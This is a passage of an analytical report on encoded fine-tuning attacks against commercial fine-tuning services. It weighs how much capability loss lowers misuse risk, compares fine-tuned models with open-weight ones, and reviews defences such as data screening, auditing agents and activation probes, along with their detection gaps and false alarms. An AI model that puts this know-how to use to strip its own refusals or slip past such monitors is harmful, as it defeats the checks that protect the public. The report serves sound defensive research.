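Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack, each success does $1 billion of damage, and an unrestricted model raises the chance of success from 2% to 5%. The model adds 20 × 0.03 × $1 billion, or $600 million of expected damage a year. If a fine-tuned model working in encoded text raises the chance only to 4%, it adds $400 million. The evaluator therefore has to estimate how much the capability loss lowers the chance of success. Subtracting 8% from the $600 million because of an 8% benchmark loss would assume that harm falls in proportion to benchmark scores, and there is no good evidence that it does.

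In the procedure Clymer and colleagues describe, testers try to get harmful answers past the safeguards, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model). A capability loss would lower these grades. But when Clymer and colleagues simulate a jailbreak that defeats the safeguards completely, they assume the model performs as well as the unrestricted version, so they deduct nothing for capability loss.

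That is a sensible default for encoded fine-tuning too. In their model, safeguards reduce risk by slowing the attacker down. Fine-tuning removes the refusals for all later requests at once, so little of that delay remains, and a provider might be tempted to count the capability loss in its place.

### The argument for a discount

Some models perform so poorly in encoded text that a risk assessment could not reasonably ignore the loss. Qwen3 8B, for instance, did no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions after encoded fine-tuning. A provider that offered only models like this could argue that they are of little use for difficult work in encoded text.

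The argument is also stronger for long tasks. Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average in the preliminary agent test, far more than on exam questions. A small loss at each step can compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task 60% of the time. If encoding lowers its success at each step by 8%, to 87.4%, it completes the task only 26% of the time, a relative loss of 57%.

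This calculation assumes that nobody notices a mistake until the end. If the user can tell when a step has failed and have the model retry it once, the completion rates become 98% and 85%, and the loss is 13%. The discount therefore depends on how easily the user can spot errors. It should be largest for a novice doing work where mistakes stay hidden for days, and smallest for tasks such as programming, where a faulty answer often produces an error message at once.

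### What Anthropic's advice requires

Zhu and colleagues advise against applying any discount for jailbroken models without testing the specific model, jailbreak and task. Their advice allows a provider to apply a discount it has measured, but measuring one is harder than it seems.

A result for one model doesn't carry over to its successor, so the provider has to repeat the tests with every release. The provider also has to use the smallest loss a capable customer could achieve, not an average over several methods. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a provider that had tried only the older training procedure would have claimed a capability loss seven times too large on the school science test.

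The tasks used to measure the capability loss should resemble the misuse that worries the provider. A loss measured on long laboratory planning tasks doesn't justify a lower estimate of hacking risk, and a loss measured on exam questions may understate the loss on either.

Assuming no loss could make some harmless models look dangerous. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations with too many cautious assumptions risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. A provider that thinks the assumption is too strict for its model can run the tests, and it is better placed to do so than any outsider because it has the weights, a helpful-only version and its own fine-tuning service.

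### What the model can still do

Suppose a provider has two models, which score 70% and 85% on a test of dangerous knowledge. After encoded fine-tuning, the stronger model loses 8% of its score and falls to 78.2%, which is still about eight points above the weaker model's original score. If the provider already considers the weaker model too dangerous to release without safeguards, the loss is no reason to be more lenient with the stronger one.

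A small percentage loss can also be misleading, because the model may have had little ability to begin with. A model that normally scores 30% and loses only 2% of that still scores just 29.4%.

Zhu and colleagues' experiments provide a real example. The table compares the scores of an unimpaired Sonnet 4.5 with the average scores of Opus 4.6 under the 28 jailbreaks.

| Benchmark | Sonnet 4.5, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, jailbroken |
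|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 74.2% | 70.9% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio | 86.4% | 83.5% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text | 61.5% | 62.4% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 62.0% | 64.6% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios | 66.7% | 62.7% | 73.2% |

At maximum thinking, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks, by between 1.4 and 13.1 points. It outscored Sonnet 4.5 on only two in the standard set-up, which suggests that much of its advantage came from longer thinking, which Sonnet 4.5 didn't get. The last column is still the right one for a risk assessment if customers can buy that much thinking.

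Anthropic filters Sonnet 4.5's inputs and outputs, so the company evidently thinks refusals alone don't make that model safe enough. A jailbroken model that scores higher than Sonnet 4.5 on the same biology tests presumably needs filters too.

Developers' own rules also use thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, classes a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Under such a rule, a capability loss matters if it takes the model below the threshold. A model far above the threshold could lose a third of its capability and still be classed as High, while a 5% loss might be enough to take a model just above the threshold below it. In the second case, though, the measurement uncertainty is likely to be larger than the model's margin above the threshold.

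### What an attacker could get elsewhere

A weakened commercial model adds little danger if people can already download a better one. OpenAI had to consider this comparison in August 2025, when it was about to release the weights of its gpt-oss model. Anyone could then retrain the model to remove its refusals, so testing it with them intact would have shown little about the risk.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made the most dangerous version of an open-weight model that they could. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and millions of dollars' worth of computing. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero while scores on benchmarks such as GPQA stayed about the same. They then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately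 on hacking exercises.

They judged absolute risk by comparing the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already placed below the "High" level. They judged marginal risk, meaning the danger added to what already existed, by comparing the results with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. It generally beat the other open-weight models, though often by a small margin. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. Training on hacking tasks hardly improved its hacking performance, and every version scored below o3. The researchers concluded that the release would add a small amount of biological risk, and OpenAI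 released the model.

The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious because the team didn't give those models the same dangerous training. That training might have closed the gap.

A fine-tuning provider can adapt the study's method by comparing its fine-tuned model's score on encoded text with the best open-weight model's score on plain text. The open-weight score doesn't need to be lowered to account for lost capability, because the gpt-oss experiment showed that someone who has the weights can remove refusals without much loss. Both models should be tested with the same tools and similar effort.

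Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at marginal risk. If each new open-weight model is slightly more capable than the last, every release can seem harmless by comparison, while the series reaches a dangerous level. The same could happen if companies used each other's services as the comparison. A provider therefore also needs an absolute limit on risk. Unlike a developer that has released its weights, a provider can withdraw a model when the comparison changes.

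#### How far open-weight models trail in late 2026

Recent estimates mostly put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that the lag on hacking tests was six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on those tests.

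Two government bodies tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that GLM-5.2 lagged the frontier by four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. Safeguards hardly interfered with the testing. A long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the Claude models it matched.

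The lag shows no clear trend. On AISI's hacking tests, it has shrunk from the six to ten months measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI put the overall lag at only three months in October 2025. AISI also cautions that its results don't apply to other capabilities, so a provider worried about biology should run biology tests on the open-weight model itself.

Expressing the capability loss in months makes it easier to compare with this lag. At maximum thinking, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored within five points of an unimpaired Opus 4.5 on every benchmark. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the jailbreaks set Opus 4.6 back by about three months. This estimate is rough and probably too low, because Opus 4.5 didn't get the same amount of thinking. Still, three months is slightly less than the usual lag of open-weight models, so even after the loss,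 a provider's newest model could remain a little ahead of any model an attacker could download.

The size of the loss matters less for older models. Microsoft's customers can fine-tune GPT-4.1, which is weaker than GPT-5.2. Someone who has GLM-5.2 would gain little from removing GPT-4.1's safety training, even if encoding caused no loss in capability.

Long tasks complicate the comparison, because the closed model loses more in code but open-weight models are also further behind. The exam results can't show which effect is larger, so the provider has to test both kinds of model on the same long tasks.

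### From benchmark scores to real harm

All of these comparisons use test scores, and a high score doesn't prove that a model helps anyone do harm. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was not clear whether a novice could use the model's knowledge to succeed in a laboratory.

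*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included measuring liquids, growing cells and assembling DNA. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet but no language models, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

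The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, completion of the three core tasks. Four people (5.2%) succeeded with the models and five (6.6%) without them. The group with models did better at growing cells, 68.8% to 55.3%, but this could have been chance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked.

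So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the lower rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had also predicted rates that were too high, at 12% and 27%.

The trial suggests that in mid-2025 even an unrestricted model with no capability loss gave novices only modest help with physical work. Adjusting for the capability lost through encoded fine-tuning would have reduced an effect already too small for the trial to detect. The trial also casts doubt on using benchmark scores to estimate harm. If near-expert scores brought so little practical benefit, a model that lost a tenth of its score might not lose a tenth of that benefit.

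Language models may help much more when the whole task is on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on such biology tasks than novices with only the internet. The model's answer is often the finished product in such work, so its errors should also matter more.

### Why the trial may not apply to current models

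The models in the trial are now well over a year old. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. The kind of mistake that held participants back has since become less common.

People often attribute results like these to novices' lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing the work and is hard to put into words. A better model might not help much with that. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had also frequently given incorrect advice, including about which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. The advice had become more accurate by 2026, when a newer model recommended the correct pieces and method. This doesn't show that novices' experiments would succeed more often, but it removes one reason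 to expect them to fail.

The finding also affects how much a capability loss should count. Slightly worse encoded advice would hardly have mattered if a lack of manual skill had been the only obstacle. But if wrong advice was a large part of the problem, an encoded channel that brings back some of the errors could reduce the danger. The size of that reduction depends on whether the errors affect the details that decide the outcome, which an average score doesn't measure.

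People may also have become better at using the models. Participants had only four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work for advice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because software built around the models could make them more helpful. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months and says we don't yet know whether the trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

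A trial could in principle measure the discount directly, by giving one group an unrestricted model and another the same model working in encoded text. But the likely losses are too small for this to be practical. If encoding lowered the success rate from 60% to 55%, a relative loss of 8%, the trial would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams, or about 44 for each combination of its four subjects and three groups. To estimate a loss of a few per cent, a provider will have to rely on benchmarks and expert judgement, even though both pointed to a larger effect than Hong and colleagues found.

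## How a provider can check fine-tuning jobs

A provider can check a fine-tuning job before training, after training and while the customer uses the finished model. Filters and safety tests built for plain text miss nearly all encoded fine-tuning. Newer checks can detect it, but the best-documented audit catches about half of malicious jobs, and most of the jobs it flags would come from honest customers.

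### Screening the training data

Content filters work against crude attempts but often miss disguised data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that several layers of checks can detect openly harmful data. Egler ran OpenAI's moderation filter on the training data of eight malicious jobs, two of them encoded, and it flagged nothing in most of the datasets. The same filter flagged 10.75% of the examples in HelpSteer, a public dataset of harmless requests and answers. One flagged passage was a general reflection on death. A filter strict enough to reject most of the malicious datasets would therefore have rejected HelpSteer too.

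*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed that checking examples one at a time is limited in principle, because individually harmless examples can teach harmful behaviour together. A provider therefore has to assess what the whole dataset would teach.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes SALVE, a method that a provider could use to check a fine-tuning dataset. SALVE searches for the instruction that would make a model most likely to give the answers in the dataset. It first finds a set of numbers that has this effect when used in place of the instruction, while the model's weights stay fixed. It then asks the model to put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. In one experiment, the researchers told a model to love a particular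 animal and had it write only number sequences. From those sequences alone, SALVE recovered an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs.

The team also tried SALVE on encoded harmful data, running it four times for each combination of two open-weight models and four codes. In all eight combinations, at least one run produced a description that called for or referred to harmful behaviour. When the researchers used a model that had not learned the code, all but one of the results were generic. SALVE therefore needs a model that has learned the code, but the provider doesn't have to decode the data.

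The experiment doesn't show how often SALVE would raise a false alarm about harmless data in a code the model knows. If a provider flagged a job when any of four independent runs looked harmful, a 5% chance of a false alarm in each run would become a 19% chance for the job. Many of the descriptions recovered with Gemma 4 31B were statements about refusing harmful requests, which counted as references to harm. A customer's data for training a model to refuse politely might lead to the same description.

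### What plain-text tests miss

A model that has lost its safety training only for encoded requests still passes a safety test in plain text. Egler found that several of the malicious models looked fairly safe on a standard set of 330 harmful requests and were dangerous only when the requests took the form used in training.

An ordinary capability benchmark can reveal general damage from the fine-tuning, but it doesn't measure how well the model reads, reasons or writes in encoded text. To test for harm or capability loss there, the provider needs to know the encoding, and the best place to find it is the training data.

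Plain-text tests also flag honest customers. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tunes of eight open-weight models using harmless data. In 84 of them, or 61%, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data caused most of the loss of refusals, while school mathematics and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. Weaker refusals are therefore poor evidence of bad intent, though a provider may still want to hold back a model that has stopped refusing, whoever trained it.

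Tests that use a model's internal activations may raise fewer false alarms. *CANARY* (2026) describes one that flagged training on harmful medical advice but not on a harmless legal persona or random tokens. A test based on the model's answers detected the medical advice only when it made up at least 7.5% of the training data. The result for random tokens suggests that strange-looking data isn't enough to trigger the activation test. But random tokens have no meaning to learn, so encoded harmless text could still trigger it.

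### Auditing agents

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates a fine-tuning job much as a human reviewer might. Egler built one with John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini, using Claude Sonnet 4 and giving it access to the data and to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The agent decided what to examine, then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses the score at which a job counts as malicious.

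The researchers tested the agent on the eight malicious jobs and five harmless ones, all run on OpenAI models. The harmless jobs used two general datasets, protein data, text in Kashmiri, and insecure computer code written for teaching. The agent audited every job 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of harmless ones per set.

The table shows the share of malicious audits the agent caught (the true positive rate) at three false positive rates. A false positive is a harmless audit that the agent flagged.

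| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard set of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Reading training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Reading and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Reading, questioning, standard requests | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Reading, questioning, adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
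| Reading, questioning, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Reading, questioning, adapted requests, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same four tools plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent's most useful single tool was reading the training data. Questioning the models achieved almost nothing on its own, because the agent didn't know what to ask. The largest improvement at a low false positive rate came from letting the agent adapt the standard harmful requests to match the training data, for instance by encoding them. This raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 1.9% to 45.3%.

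A cheaper model wrote the summaries by reading the entire dataset in blocks and reporting anything suspicious, so the agent no longer depended on the few examples it happened to open. The summaries helped the agent find a job in which only 1% of the examples were malicious. The agent used Python mainly to encode requests and decode answers.

The main result is a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, with every tool available. This is less reliable than it looks because there were only 100 harmless audits, so a 1% rate allows a single false alarm. Allowing none would reduce detection to 6.2%. Adding Python appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2% at the 1% rate, but the gain is less than one percentage point at a 5% rate, so most of the apparent increase must come from the scores of a few harmless audits. The researchers also used the same audits to pick the best of nine sets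 of tools, which tends to overstate the chosen set's performance.

The 56.2% detection rate is an average over all eight malicious jobs, only two of which were encoded, so it should not be read as the rate for encoded fine-tuning. The agent caught each of the eight at least some of the time, including both encoded ones.

Repeating the audit gave a more stable result. Ten agents investigated the same job, then another agent read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. When the agents could only examine the training data and question the models, this method caught 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so even ten audits and a final review should cost much less than the training.

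Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead made fine-tuned models describe what they had learned. They trained hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have known habits, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small addition to the weights that made each copy report its own habit. A provider could attach the same addition to a customer's model and ask the model what it had learned.

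The researchers tried this on nine models that had undergone encoded fine-tuning. A program condensed each model's answers into five guesses about what that model had learned, and at least one guess was right in 57.8% of attempts. The method worked at least once on seven of the nine models, although the method's training had included no encoded text. The models' answers included statements that they would help with harmful requests, but no mention of the code.

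That figure can't be compared with the agent's 56.2% because it has no accompanying false positive rate. Shenoy and colleagues say the rate is high, with models often reporting habits they don't have. Such a report is a reason to investigate a job further but weak grounds for rejecting it.

### Watching the model in use

If a malicious job gets through, the provider can still monitor the customer's requests and the model's answers. The main evidence on how well this works for encoded text comes from CIFR, the Cipher Fine-tuning Robustness benchmark, which *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* introduced in 2025.

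The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B separately on each dataset. Six harmless fine-tunes covered general conversation, protein science and distillation, and 57 more each covered one exam subject. Another seven models were trained to answer harmful requests, each in a different code. The researchers trained their own detector without three of these codes, including one from a family absent from the training data, to test whether it would work on new codes.

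That detector was a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, h₁ to hₙ. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The probe then converts the score into a probability of harm, 1 / (1 + e^−score). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate known harmful examples from harmless ones. The CIFR probe read only the last token of the input, at layer 32, though neighbouring layers worked about as well. The provider could block requests above a set probability and send those in a lower range for review.

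The researchers compared the probe with OpenAI's text moderation, a separate Claude model, and the fine-tuned Llama model judging its own inputs. The last column of the table covers the harmless fine-tunes, which CIFR tests with ordinary requests and harmful ones in plain text.

| Check | Encoded harm caught, worst to best code | Accuracy on harmless fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Text moderation | 0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |
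| Separate Claude model | 45.8–100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| Fine-tuned model judging itself | 87.4–99.9% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Linear probe | 96.8–100% | 99.6–100% |

The probe caught 96.8%, 99.3% and 99.5% of the harmful requests in the three codes that were not in its training data. The separate model caught all the harmful requests in five of the seven codes but only 46% and 81% in the other two, so its average would mislead a provider whose customer can choose the code.

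However, CIFR tested the seven encoded models only on harmful requests, so a check that flagged every encoded text would have scored 100%. The instructions to both language-model judges warned of hidden messages, which encouraged the judges to do something close to this. The probe could also have learned to flag encoded text in general, because all the encoded examples in its training were harmful. Any of the three checks might therefore flag a customer's harmless data if it were written in an unusual notation.

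*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* gives better evidence that a probe can respond to meaning. Its probe was built for the original Llama 3.1 8B. Before the model learned the five codes tested, the probe could barely separate harmful from harmless texts written in them, ranking the harmful text higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the model learned the codes, the same probe reached the 98.85% reported above without retraining. A probe that reacted only to strange characters should not have improved like that.

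The two studies differ on what training data a probe needs. In CIFR, a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar codes until the researchers added at least one family of codes to its training data. The probe in the later study combined activations from many layers and checked several stretches of text for evidence, which may explain why it transferred more easily.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which token it reads. Cao and colleagues trained probes on original models and applied them unchanged to their 138 harmless fine-tunes. At the last token of the request, the probes missed at most 3% of harmful requests. A few fixed tokens follow the request to mark the start of the model's answer. At the last of these, the probes missed a median of 39% in the models whose refusals had weakened. The requests were in plain text, but a provider that plans to use one probe on every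 customer's model should probably test both positions, or include fine-tuned models in the probe's training as CIFR did.

A probe takes little enough compute to run on every request. The one in the later study had 262,000 weights, while a comparable classifier made by fine-tuning a language model added about 90 million. A user who keeps sending harmful requests also gives the probe many chances to detect one. At the worst CIFR detection rate, 96.8%, the chance of missing five harmful requests in a row would be 0.032⁵, or about 3 in 100 million, if misses were independent. Misses usually won't be independent, because whatever hides one request may hide the next. Still, a long harmful task needs many requests, and a model that makes more mistakes in code needs more retries, so the lost capability could make the user easier to detect even when it doesn't stop them.

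Neither CIFR nor the later study tested the probe against an attacker who knew about it and tried to defeat it. This gap matters especially for a fine-tuning service, because the customer's training changes the activations that the probe reads.

### Six real alarms and a hundred false ones

Suppose 10 of every 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. A detector with the auditing agent's main reported rates would catch 56.2% of the 10, or about 6. It would also flag 1% of the 9,990 harmless jobs, or about 100. Only about 1 in 19 flagged jobs would be malicious, and about 4 malicious jobs would go undetected.

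The number of false alarms in this example could be anywhere from 3 to 540, because one false positive in 100 audits is consistent with a true rate of about 0.03% to 5.4%. The real uncertainty is probably wider, since this range treats the 100 audits as independent and they covered only five harmless jobs. A provider would need to test the agent on hundreds of real customers' jobs to know its false positive rate.

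A second check can reduce the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, running it on the flagged jobs would leave about 3 malicious jobs and 1 false alarm. In practice, the two checks may well make mistakes on the same datasets. Human review is slower but practical at this scale. Reviewing all 106 flagged jobs at an hour each would take about 19 hours for each malicious job found.

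Some customers would face more false alarms than others. In the Egler audits, the agent gave the protein data high risk scores because it mistook the data for false medical information. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not particularly helpful or coherent. The teaching examples of insecure code looked dangerous because someone could misuse them. Scientists could also face false alarms once their models are in use, since the probe in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* still raised them in long expert conversations full of technical terms.

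Some of these alarms reflect a real loss of safety that the customer did not intend. Others occur because a persistent agent can get even a harmless model to misbehave. To help tell the two apart, the provider can ask the original model the same questions in the same form. If the original model's answers are equally harmful, the customer's data did not cause the problem.

### Can auditors keep up with the codes?

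A model that is skilled with a code loses less capability when it is fine-tuned on data written in that code. The same skill should also help the model read a customer's data as an auditor. If so, the models that capability loss protects least would also be the best at detecting encoded fine-tuning.

Progress since 2024 supports this. In 2024, GPT-4 could not decode either of the two codes that Halawi and colleagues used. A year later, Claude Sonnet 4 worked out both from examples in the training data, though it had more difficulty with one. GPT-6 Astra's success with historical ciphers suggests that newer models should do even better.

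Recognising harm also seems to take less skill than answering well. Halawi and colleagues asked their fine-tuned GPT-4 to judge its own encoded answers, and it flagged 99.2% of them as harmful, despite a chance-corrected capability loss of 29% on science questions. On answers from the version that still refused most harmful requests, its verdicts matched those on the decoded text 95% of the time, so it was not simply flagging everything. In CIFR, the probe caught 96.8% of harmful requests in one code, even though Llama 3.1 70B had a corrected loss of 48% in that code.

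But the customer trained the model that reads the code best, and could have trained it to label harmful text as safe. An independent auditor avoids that problem but can learn the code only from a sample of the data, while the customer's model may have learned from thousands of examples. On the two codes in CIFR that the separate Claude model had trouble with, the fine-tuned model still caught 87% and 89% of the harmful requests when it judged itself.

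Probes and SALVE offer a partial way out, because they use the fine-tuned model's knowledge of the code without asking for its verdict.

Future models may learn harder codes in training faster than auditors learn to read them from examples. A provider can watch for this by measuring, on the same codes, how much capability the fine-tuned model loses and how much encoded harm the auditor recognises. The most worrying result would be a code with which the model loses little capability and the auditor recognises little of the harm.

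## What the evidence means for offering fine-tuning

A provider can open fine-tuning to everyone and check the jobs, limit it to vetted customers, offer it only on weaker models, or not offer it at all. The best choice depends mainly on how dangerous the model would be without its refusals. The capability a model loses when it is fine-tuned on encoded data should change the decision only if the model is close to the limit of what the provider considers safe.

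### OpenAI's closure

OpenAI is withdrawing self-serve fine-tuning in three steps. On 7 May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to create new training jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini shut down on 14 January 2027, eight days after new training ends. OpenAI had already scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down in October 2026. Some developers may be able to keep using a retired model by arranging dedicated capacity.

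*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes OpenAI's email explaining the decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. None of these reasons concerns safety, so the closure is not evidence that OpenAI found encoded fine-tuning too hard to control.

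OpenAI's wind-down of fine-tuning probably removes little danger in the short run, since the GPT-4.1 models are weaker than the best models anyone can download. It has a larger effect on models that OpenAI might otherwise have let customers fine-tune. According to Sawers, the company won't add new models for fine-tuning during the wind-down.

### What other companies offer

Microsoft sells fine-tuning of some of the same models and is keeping it open for longer. It gave new customers until 31 March 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o, promised that training would continue until at least the end of September, and plans to run the resulting models until 31 March 2027. It also offers GPT-4.1 and, in private preview, GPT-5. In late 2025, it added open-weight models including Ministral 3B and Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 32B lost only 5–9% of its benchmark scores after encoded fine-tuning in the 2026 tests.

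Microsoft checks the training data and the finished model in a private workspace for each customer, keeps only the verdict, and doesn't charge for a job that fails the checks. Its description of the checks covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, so it doesn't show which checks apply to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 or the open-weight models.

Google has been quicker to open its faster, cheaper Flash models to fine-tuning than its larger Pro models. In June 2026, StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* listed Gemini 3.5 Flash as tunable, but the only Pro model it listed was the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Customers can also tune Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. Sawers reported in May that enterprise customers could still fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock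 service, but did not say which versions or what checks Amazon runs.

Thinking Machines, which specialises in customisation, has gone furthest towards open access. In December 2025 it ended the waiting list for its fine-tuning service, as Thinking Machines' *Tinker* announced, and added Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights. In July 2026 it released its own model, Inkling, which people can download or fine-tune on the service. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), customers could fine-tune the company's next model from 5 November, and the public would get the weights a week later if outside safety testing was complete.

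Thinking Machines' published rules rely largely on contract. Its *Service Terms of Use* give it the right, "but not the obligation", to monitor what customers do, and let it suspend customers immediately for breaking its rules. Its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* forbids customers to remove a model's safety measures in order to produce prohibited content. Such terms help a provider act against misuse only after it has detected the misuse some other way.

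### Open access with checks

This option keeps the service available to newcomers and small firms, and automated audits add little to the price of a job. It also leaves the provider with some control. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning services as a stage between ordinary access and releasing the weights. Customers can do more harm with them than with prompts alone, but the provider can still monitor use, maintain safeguards and withdraw access.

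That control depends on the model staying on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines' service terms let customers download the weights of certain open models with their own modifications. After a download, the provider can no longer run a probe on the customer's requests, and monitoring a model in use was the most accurate check in published tests. A provider that allows downloads has to rely on the data screen and the audit, and the best-documented audit misses nearly half of malicious jobs.

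Those misses matter less for a model whose weights are already public. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines trained versions of it to comply with harmful requests and tested them on biology, chemistry and hacking. The company concluded that these versions were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. Someone who removed Inkling's refusals through the company's fine-tuning service would therefore gain little that they couldn't get by downloading the model.

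A customer who fine-tunes a public model through a provider gains the use of the provider's hardware. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) specifies eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or sixteen H200s to run the full version of the model, and four B300s to run a compressed one. Few individuals own such machines, and training usually needs more memory than running a model. Customers can rent the hardware elsewhere, but a provider that supplies both the hardware and the training software makes the work easier. It therefore still has a reason to check jobs on public models.

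Checks that miss nearly half of malicious jobs are not enough on their own for a model stronger than any that people can download. Improving the checks requires measuring an auditor's false alarms on hundreds of real jobs, but Thinking Machines promises not to use customers' data to improve its technology, and Microsoft keeps only the verdict from its evaluation. Thinking Machines does reserve the right to review data for safety purposes, which might cover testing an auditor, but a provider would do better to state in its terms that it may use data for such tests.

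Mistaken or inconsistent checks also cause problems for honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a dataset had passed the safety tests and later failed them with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again.

### Vetted customers only

Vetting customers reduces the number of malicious jobs submitted. If 10 of 10,000 jobs are malicious, as before, and the audit catches 56.2% of them, about 4 get through. If vetting keeps out 9 of the 10, the expected number that get through falls to 0.44. The audit would still flag about 100 harmless jobs, and only about 1 in 180 flagged jobs would be malicious, compared with 1 in 19 without vetting. Reviewers who almost never find anything may stop looking carefully, so a provider with vetted customers may do better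 to set a higher threshold for alarms or audit each job several times.

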